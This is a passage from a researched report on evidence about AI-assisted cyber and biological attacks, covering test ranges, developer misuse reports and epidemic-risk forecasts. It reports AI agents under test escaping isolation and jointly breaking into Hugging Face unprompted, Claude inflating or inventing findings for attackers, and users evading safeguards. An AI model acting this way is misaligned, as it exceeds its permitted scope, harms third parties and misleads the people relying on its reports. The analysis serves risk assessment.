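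*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) provides some direct evidence about cyberattacks on physical equipment. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, which would leave defenders very little time to react.

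Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports on tests by Frenos, a cybersecurity company, in which three leading models wrote workable plans for attacks on water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. The best model that anyone can download did so in 36%. However, the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos did not claim that the models could choose a target and carry out an attack on their own. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results.

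Causing a long regional blackout is also harder than moving equipment in a laboratory. Each plant has its own machinery, and many have safety devices that work separately from the main controls. Operators may also be able to run equipment by hand. But attackers do not always need to reach industrial equipment. Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline after ransomware hit its business computers, partly because it feared the attack would spread to the controls. A model that can only take over office networks could therefore interrupt a physical service.

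The simulations cover only one organisation at a time, so they do not measure how many victims an attacker could reach at once. Tests on real software come closer to measuring this. Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system, and Irregular confirmed that it affected several versions, including the latest. An attacker could exploit a flaw like that against many organisations, even if each had a separate network. The number at risk would depend on how many were reachable from the internet and how fast they installed a fix. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible for the products, but an attacker using a model would keep them secret.

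In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. A hostile update to software this widely installed could cause similar disruption and also delete data, which would make recovery slower. To send one, an attacker would first have to take over the supplier's system for distributing updates. Zero Energy did not test that task, although suppliers also have company networks of the kind it simulates.

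None of the ranges measures how long victims would take to restore their systems, because a run ends when the model reaches its goal. Much of the harm from a real attack depends on that recovery time. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. The damage would have been far greater if the attackers had destroyed equipment that took months to replace.

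Recovery also varies among victims of the same failure. After the CrowdStrike accident, most large American airlines were close to normal within a few days, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can isolate and restore damaged systems while keeping essential services running. An attack on many organisations at once would make this harder because they would all need the same small pool of specialists, so the cost to each victim could rise with the number of victims.

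## How AI has been misused so far

Evidence about actual harm has to come from real misuse, because tests on simulated networks and harmless laboratory tasks can't hurt anyone. Most of the detailed accounts come from AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do and ban users who break the rules.

Whether a case is evidence about frequency or severity depends on whether the victims were harmed by separate attacks or the same one. If one person uses AI to break into 14 organisations one after another, those are 14 attacks, and the case is evidence that AI makes attacks more frequent. If the same person uses AI to break into one supplier and takes the data of 200 of its customers, that is one attack with many victims, and the case is evidence that AI makes attacks more severe. AI can also increase the harm to each victim, for example by helping a thief stay undetected for longer.

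### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

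This saving in labour let the operators pursue many targets at once, so AI probably increased the number of victims, but there is little sign that it increased the harm to each one. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools and stole information, as state spies did before AI. Claude's reports also contained exaggerated and sometimes made-up findings, such as passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which professional hackers can do more easily than beginners.

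### Small groups with many victims

Less capable attackers have also reached many organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Another criminal, who had only basic coding skills, sold ransomware that AI had helped to write. AI seems to have increased the number of victims in the first case. The second criminal probably could not have made the ransomware alone, but the number of people it harmed is unknown.

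A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table's last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's accounts, because nobody could observe the same attackers working without AI.

| Attackers | Organisations reached | Main harm | What AI probably raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One political hacktivist** | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached | Exposure of people's political views and personal data | Number of victims and harm per victim |
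| **Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group** | Several companies and thousands of their customers | Data theft and extortion | Number of victims |
| **A Russian-speaking extortionist** | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Stolen access to AI models | Number of targets |
| **A Chinese-speaking group that included two students** | About 50 targeted, at least 3 breached | Stolen student and citizen records | Number of targets |
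| **Suspected Russian state spies** | More than 20 targeted | Stolen emails, identity records and drone technology | Number of victims and perhaps harm per victim |

The hacktivist, a French speaker who worked alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including users' political opinions. They then combined stolen data with earlier leaks and built a site where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Leaked records can do more harm once strangers can search them, so this is one of the few cases where AI probably increased both the number of victims and the harm to each.

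The ShinyHunters cases come closest to an infrastructure-scale attack. The criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a breach of another supplier exposed thousands of organisations. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The criminals copied data but did not shut down the services these customers depended on. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, so AI may have helped it work faster without making its biggest attacks bigger.

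The group with the two students did less damage than its list of targets suggests. It tried to break into security products at several government organisations, but the confirmed thefts were limited. Its research is more worrying, because its AI agents searched for unknown flaws in such products around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

The Russian spies used AI to rebuild their malicious software whenever a security product detected it. This could increase the harm to each victim by giving the spies more time inside a network. They stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

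Anthropic argues that AI has lowered the cost of an attack but left the potential reward largely unchanged, so targets that used to be too small to be worth attacking are now profitable. For example, suppose an attack on a small firm brings in $2,000 on average. If AI cuts the labour it requires from $5,000 to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile. Attacks then become more common while the average loss per attack falls, as we would expect if AI mainly adds limited attacks.

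However, Anthropic also writes in the same report that cybercrime has grown in "scale and severity". It notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. Attacks in which AI acts more independently are therefore not always more harmful.

A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems, rather than in technical skill. If so, a lack of skill will limit the size of cyberattacks less than it used to. But a ban shows only that someone attempted misuse, so the total doesn't show how many attempts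 succeeded.

### Attacks on utilities and industrial systems

The best-documented case of AI misuse against a utility is a failed attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. It was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 in which an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the campaign was aimed at nine Mexican government agencies. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that the attacker broke into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connected to the industrial systems and identified it as important, although the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of such systems. The attempt to get from that server into the controls failed.

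Dragos concluded that AI saved the attacker time but supplied no new way of attacking industrial equipment. There was no physical harm, but AI drew the attacker's attention to a more dangerous target than the one they had set out to rob. If that server had been less well protected, a data theft might have become an attack on the water supply.

In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in the United States. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said over 100 systems were targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, 2026). Some utilities told residents to boil their water or switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). The attackers hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota in two days, but disabled only one treatment plant, for a few hours (Mondaq,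 *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*, 2026).

It is unclear whether AI played any part in the July disruption. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported in mid-August that there was no evidence that it had, and that most of the victims were small systems with default or weak passwords (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026). Days later, five American agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption. The warning is evidence that attackers are using AI against infrastructure, but it does not establish that AI caused the July disruption.

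*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. That would explain why more groups could attack utilities, but these attacks still had limited effects. On 23 November, the FBI was still warning about attacks on water systems (*FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems*, Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026).

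The link to AI is clearer in a July 2026 hacking campaign. CBINEWS reports that the attackers used a framework built on freely available AI agents, with up to eight agents dividing the work. They broke into at least seven energy companies and a nuclear safety regulator and stole data and passwords. AI seems to have increased the number of victims, but the article is a second-hand account. It mentions no interruption to energy supplies.

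Attackers can also cause widespread physical damage without any known help from AI. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, which spoiled food and reportedly started fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that there was no confirmed evidence of AI use. If attacks like this become more common as AI improves, that would therefore be weak evidence that AI was responsible.

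### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The reported harm was a break-in at one company, so this report classes the attack as limited. A criminal with 700 agents could divide them among hundreds of victims or use them all against one important supplier.

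### Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

People have also consulted chatbots before physical attacks. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations, while OpenAI said the information ChatGPT gave him was already public. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. That month, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. He had reportedly used ChatGPT to prepare.

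A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 because of violent content. This is weaker evidence than the other cases that AI helps attackers, because a person can discuss violence with a chatbot without learning anything that makes an attack more likely to succeed, and attacks with guns or knives require little technical advice.

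All of these attacks were limited, and attacks of the same kinds happened before chatbots existed. The Las Vegas attacker had military training, so he was not a typical novice. Nobody knows whether, without AI, the others would have given up, used a search engine or done the same thing.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI-assisted planning to increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed. They are less confident that it would make attacks more severe, because the attacker still has to carry out the physical steps. But they call greater severity a "realistic possibility", roughly a 40–50% chance on the British government scale they use. They predict the direction of each change but not its size, and their predictions depend on attackers getting access to sufficiently capable AI.

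### Five cases of biological research

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all concern research by working scientists, and at least three of the projects had links to a military institute or a state research programme. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it reports no release of a pathogen or toxin and no victims.

Three cases involved viruses. In the first, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a known virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that served dozens of researchers, and its operator regained access within days of being banned. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research materials. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting an animal virus to mammals.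 The safeguards restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

In the third case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application was for research on genes that help a family of viruses evade the immune system, and it described removing one such gene to make a virus less harmful. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system. AI sped up the writing, but the experiments would still take far longer than the application.

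The other two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. If someone misused this work, it would be more likely to lead to a limited attack than an epidemic. Anthropic's biological safeguards did not block most of the work because their main purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

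The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research behind these efforts was legitimate. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These five cases give some support to the view that organisations that already have scientists and laboratories are the more immediate danger. They provide less evidence about novices, who may never get far enough to become a notable case because the safeguards are designed to block their requests. The cases also do not show that AI has increased the maximum harm an attack could do, since none is known to have produced a more dangerous pathogen.

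Kaelber (2026), a virus researcher, responds to these cases in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks specialised AI tools already let moderately skilled people change important properties of existing viruses, although the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and users still need supplies that others can control. He reports that among proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, about one in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. In 2022, a team that could test only ten designs would have had about a 1% chance of finding one that worked, but it would now almost certainly find one. This improvement helps small teams more than large ones, although a working protein is still a long way from a virus that spreads among people.

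### Which cases go unseen

Each developer sees only its own users. The operator in the first biological case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and people who run freely available models on their own computers may leave no record with any developer. Investigators often cannot tell from the damage whether an attacker used AI. In Mexico, they could tell from the attacker's files, a large collection of which the security company Gambit had recovered, including scripts that Claude had written.

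Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, so their average number of victims cannot be used to estimate the average for all AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic also stopped these operations, some of which would probably have caused more harm otherwise. But it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its monitoring works, and outsiders cannot easily check its estimates of what AI contributed.

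The cyber cases also involved weaker models than those that did best in the recent tests on simulated networks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. So the cases are better evidence of what attackers did with earlier models than of what they could do with the strongest ones.

### What quiet years can show

No known AI-assisted attack has started an epidemic. How reassuring this is depends on how often one would expect such an attack. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

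*Chance of no attack = e^(−λT)*

This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, so T years without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. After three years without an attack, that limit is about one attack a year.

| True rate of attacks | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| **One in 1,000 years** | 99.7% |
| **0.7% a year** | 97.9% |
| **1% a year** | 97.0% |
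| **10% a year** | 74.1% |
| **One a year** | 5.0% |

The first two rows match the earlier worked example, in which AI multiplied the chance of an epidemic by seven. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 49.6% after three years without such an epidemic. Ruling out a rate of 0.7% a year with 95% confidence would take about 430 years without one.

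Even three years is too long a period to use, because the calculation assumes a constant rate while the models keep improving. If the models that matter have been available for only six months, the absence of recorded attacks rules out only rates above about six a year.

If victims reported limited attacks consistently, a change in their number would show up much sooner than a change in the number of catastrophic attacks. Infrastructure-scale cyberattacks fall in between. If they happened an average of once every two years before AI, and AI doubled that rate, the expected number over three years would rise from 1.5 to 3. But there would be a 19% chance of three or more even if AI had changed nothing, and a 20% chance of one or none even if it had doubled the rate.

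## Forecasts and models of AI-enabled biological attacks

Researchers cannot tell how likely an epidemic attack is from a few years without one, so they have to estimate the probability. Some ask specialists and experienced forecasters. Others divide an attack into stages, estimate the probability of success at each stage and multiply these probabilities. Most of the numbers in both methods come from judgement, but dividing an attack into stages makes it easier to see which judgements most affect the result.

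### What experts predicted in 2025

The largest survey of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

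In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one in 330 years. The median rose to 1.5%, or one in 67 years, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other AI capabilities raised the forecast by similar amounts. Superforecasters gave similar estimates.

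These answers estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic that exceeds a single level of harm, 100,000 deaths. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if the typical epidemic kills well over 100,000. But the medians do not show whether the experts expected more attackers, more successful attacks or deadlier viruses. The estimates also include epidemics that start with a laboratory accident, so attacks account for only part of the 0.3%.

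Most of the respondents thought no model would meet the condition of matching the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. When the institute put a similar question to a different panel after models had passed, the median was again 0.3%, so it doesn't follow that experts now put the risk at 1.5%. The first respondents may have given the higher figure because they imagined that by the 2030s AI would also be able to do much else that helps an attacker, and o3 passed the test without all of that.

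By the experts' median estimates, two kinds of safeguard together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Developers would have to keep their most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules. Major economies would have to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular live virus, the median estimate was 1.25% without these safeguards and 0.4% with them.

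Most of the experts (78%) had doctorates. But the institute recruited some of them from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees may be more worried than other biologists.

### How forecasters reacted to the Active Site trial

The later panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the institute asked them what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the answers with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

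| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| **Median virologist** | 30% | 40% |
| **Median superforecaster** | 8% | 16% |
| **Median of all respondents** | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so one trial cannot establish that superforecasters are better at this than virologists. Still, the virologists, who do such work for a living, expected a strikingly high share of beginners, almost a third, to succeed with only the internet. In 2025 the experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but this time most respondents overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

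Forecasters changed their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly after learning the trial's result. They were estimating the probability of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Opinions also converged, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the result, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group.

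Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what risk they would estimate if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate would roughly double, to 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the novices succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

The total risk could rise by a smaller factor than the uplift because novices account for only part of it. Suppose that a third of the 0.3% comes from novices and grows in proportion to their success, while the rest, from accidents, experts and states, stays the same. A fivefold uplift would raise the risk from novices from 0.1% to 0.5% and the total to 0.7%. A tenfold uplift would raise the total to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%, though they may not have reasoned this way.

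They did not expect such an uplift soon. Once they knew the 2025 result, their median prediction for the group with AI was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti built his model to convert results like these into a yearly risk. It covers lone attackers, meaning one to five people not acting for a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He estimates six quantities and multiplies them.

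**People of each type.** He divides potential attackers into laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else. He estimates the size of each group from American education records, removing people who could not afford the equipment and scaling the totals up to the world. These estimates are among the best-supported parts of the model.

**The share able to make a virus** is the chance that someone who tried would succeed, given a working laboratory and no police interference. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about it. He chose 20% for biologists with doctorates. Answers to the institute's 2025 survey implied about 11%, while twelve experts in an earlier study put the chance for highly skilled people at 55–75%.

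The expected number of successes depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Of those willing to spend a month on such a project, he assumes that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and a 7% chance after a year. Nearly two-thirds of the expected successes therefore came from the few who would persist for at least a year. To raise the overall rate by much, AI would have to help the larger number who give up after three to six months, which is harder than helping the most determined.

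An attacker who can make a virus must also obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid detection and release the virus. Of the people who could make a virus, Righetti estimates that 67% of biologists and 26% of non-biologists would manage this. His summary table labels these figures as the share caught or stopped, but his calculation uses them as success rates. One comparison he used was a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, in which individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases.

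He estimates that each year about one biologist in 3.3 million would spend at least a month trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. He uses one in 33 million for science graduates and one in 100 million for everyone else. He compared past interest in biological weapons with other rare crimes, such as plots to assassinate American presidents. The evidence for these figures is weak, and his range for biologists runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it.

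He estimates that a release would have about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%. It could fail because the virus might not spread well among people, the attacker might choose the wrong virus, or health authorities might contain it.

**Deaths.** Natural epidemics supply the estimate of 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

He then supposes that AI becomes a capable coach for laboratory work and planning. For laboratory work, this means that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a moderately complex virus in a three-month trial. For planning, it means that graduates with AI write attack plans that specialists rate as satisfactory. No published trial has shown a model meeting the laboratory condition. The Active Site trial, which tested models from mid-2025, found no sign of such a gain, even for a simpler virus.

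The table shows the central estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes one. The bottom row multiplies the figures above it.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number with the means** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| **Could make a virus** | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| **Would get past practical obstacles** | 67% | 26% | 26% |
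| **Would try each year, per million** | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Yearly chance of a release** | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

Each year, the three groups together have about a 0.8% chance of releasing a virus without AI's help and a 5.7% chance with it. If one release in five starts an epidemic, AI's help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. In Righetti's simulations, which draw each quantity at random from its range, the chance rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

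### Where the added risk comes from

In this model, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk at the start. Once AI can coach other people, the biologists' share falls to about a fifth, even though the risk from biologists doubles.

Righetti assumes that the share of people who get past the practical obstacles would stay the same even if AI improved their planning. He reasons that the few novices who can make a virus today are unusually able, so they would also be good at everything else. Novices who could make one only with AI's help would be less able on average, and he assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset this.

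Nearly half of the increase depends on his assumption that the share of non-biologists who would try doubles, because an easier project attracts more people. Without that assumption, the central estimates give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. No laboratory trial can test this assumption, because it concerns what people want to do.

The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. When he raised only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one in a million, the figure stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000.

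### Why the headline deaths are lower than the product

The headline figures are 2,000 deaths a year without AI's help and 14,000 with it. Taking 0.15% and 1.05% of 2.5 million gives 3,750 and about 26,000, almost twice the headline figures, because this calculation mixes two kinds of average.

The 2.5 million is a mean, and a small chance of a very deadly epidemic raises it. The range of 100,000 to 10 million is heavily skewed, so its median is only about 1 million. The headline figures are medians from the simulations. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to the headline figure of 2,000.

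The headline figures are medians, so they understate expected harm, which is a mean. If the simulated results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, as Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then be about 9,000 a year without AI's help and 60,000 with it. The proportional increase is about the same as with the medians, but AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000.

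### Adding the discovery of new viruses

In the laboratory and planning scenario, AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps people identify more dangerous viruses, by designing new ones or by bringing together existing information. There, the chance that a release starts an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the mean number of deaths rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but the headline figure for deaths reaches about 50,000.

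His upper bound for deaths in an epidemic is 10 million, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. With virus discovery, the upper bound rises to 100 million, and a log-normal curve fitted to the new range gives about a 29% chance that an epidemic kills more than 10 million people.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic killing over 10,000 | Yearly chance of one killing over 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| **No added help from AI** | 0.15% | 0.0075% (once in 13,000 years) |
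| **Laboratory and planning help** | 1.05% | 0.05% (once in 1,900 years) |
| **Virus discovery as well** | 1.3% | 0.4% (once in 260 years) |

In the model, AI help with laboratory work and planning makes epidemics of every size, including the largest, seven times as frequent. Help with discovering new viruses adds few epidemics but multiplies the frequency of the largest ones by about seven again. This second effect is more speculative. Many of the interviewed experts thought a lone novice was unlikely to find a new epidemic virus, since professional scientists struggle to do so.

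### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and gave their own estimates. Righetti chose the experts for their differing published views. One was Rocco Casagrande, the former weapons inspector who took the test tubes to the briefing next to the White House. The table gives median estimates, and 90% ranges in brackets, for the scenario with laboratory and planning help.

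| | Chance of an epidemic without AI's help | Chance with it | Deaths a year without AI's help | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Righetti** | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| **All 11 reviewers** | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| **The six experts** | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

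The experts' median chance of an epidemic triples while their median for deaths rises by only 40%, which can happen because the median for each question may come from a different person. With virus discovery as well, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths, higher than Righetti's own figure.

The reviewers disagreed much more than these medians suggest, and on some questions their ranges did not overlap. They had read a draft with his estimates before giving their own, which probably drew them towards his numbers. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because its participants had not seen his estimates. Its median for the present risk was about twice his. He suggests that laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out, may explain part of the gap.

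Most of the uncertainty in the estimates with and without AI's help concerns quantities that appear in both calculations, such as how many people would attempt an attack. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't imply that AI might make no difference. Someone who thinks almost nobody would attempt an attack should expect a low risk in either case, but could still believe that AI would multiply it by seven.

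### What the model leaves out

In the laboratory and planning scenario, AI raises the risk of catastrophe only by making catastrophic attacks more frequent, not by making individual attacks more severe. The model counts only epidemics, so it cannot show whether limited attacks would become more or less common. This result is therefore not evidence against the view that most of the attacks AI adds would be small.

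Righetti left small attacks out because he thought they would add few deaths. He cites a study that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten attacks annually that each killed over 100 people, and he thinks society would respond after the first few. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. This is a good reason to focus on epidemics when counting deaths, but a police force or hospital planning for next year would also need to know about smaller attacks.

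If we apply his rates of willingness to everyone in the three groups, between two and three people a year worldwide would spend at least a month trying to start an epidemic, or about five with AI's help. In either case, roughly 99% of them would never release a working virus, and in the model these failures do no harm. In reality, some of these people might injure someone or turn to a simpler attack. An increase in such failures would be easier to observe than an increase in epidemics, if the police made the failures public.

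The model also excludes states and organised groups, so Righetti regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. Because the model covers only these attackers, it cannot show whether AI adds more risk by helping novices or by helping organisations that already have scientists.

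### Rating attempts, success and severity separately

Kempkey and colleagues use the same three-part formula of attempts, success and severity, but give ratings in words instead of numbers. They consider how AI, combined with wars that are not between great powers, might affect catastrophic terrorism of any kind. For each of three routes, they rate how likely each part is to rise as AI advances. On their scale, "unlikely" means about 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

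| Route | Attempts | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skills and technology from war zones** | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| **Attack planning with AI** | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| **Coordination between groups with AI** | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

They never rate an increase in severity above a realistic possibility, and they consider it unlikely in the near term on all three routes. When attackers use AI for planning, the route closest to Righetti's scenario, severity is the part least certain to rise. For skills from war zones, they are more doubtful that attempts will increase, because training makes fighters more capable without giving them a new motive.

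Kempkey and colleagues support their doubts about severity by noting that bomb-making instructions have circulated for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. AI agents that could arrange purchases and operate equipment might weaken this argument, but Kempkey and colleagues consider agents least advanced at deployment. They add that biological attacks may be more severe than they assess, citing Brent and McKelvey's work on chatbots.

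These ratings are compatible with a much higher risk of catastrophe. If twice as many people attempted catastrophic attacks and twice as many of the attempts succeeded, there would be four times as many catastrophes, even if none was worse than before. Righetti's laboratory and planning scenario works in much the same way. But the ratings don't specify how large any increase would be, so "likely" could describe a 5% rise or a tenfold one.

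### Objections to forecasting events without precedent

Critics doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability for something that has never happened. An often-cited example is a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs during that period, but no attack caused the mass casualties that people feared. Yet events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time, so even a clear miss would prove little. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, has similarly argued that checking predictions of very rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy.

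Parts of the prediction are testable. The Active Site trial produced a clear result within months, and Parry and colleagues could identify which forecasters had come closest. Such tests are useful, but someone who predicts a laboratory trial well may be no good at predicting an attack that happens once in several centuries, because the two questions share little beyond the difficulty of the laboratory work.

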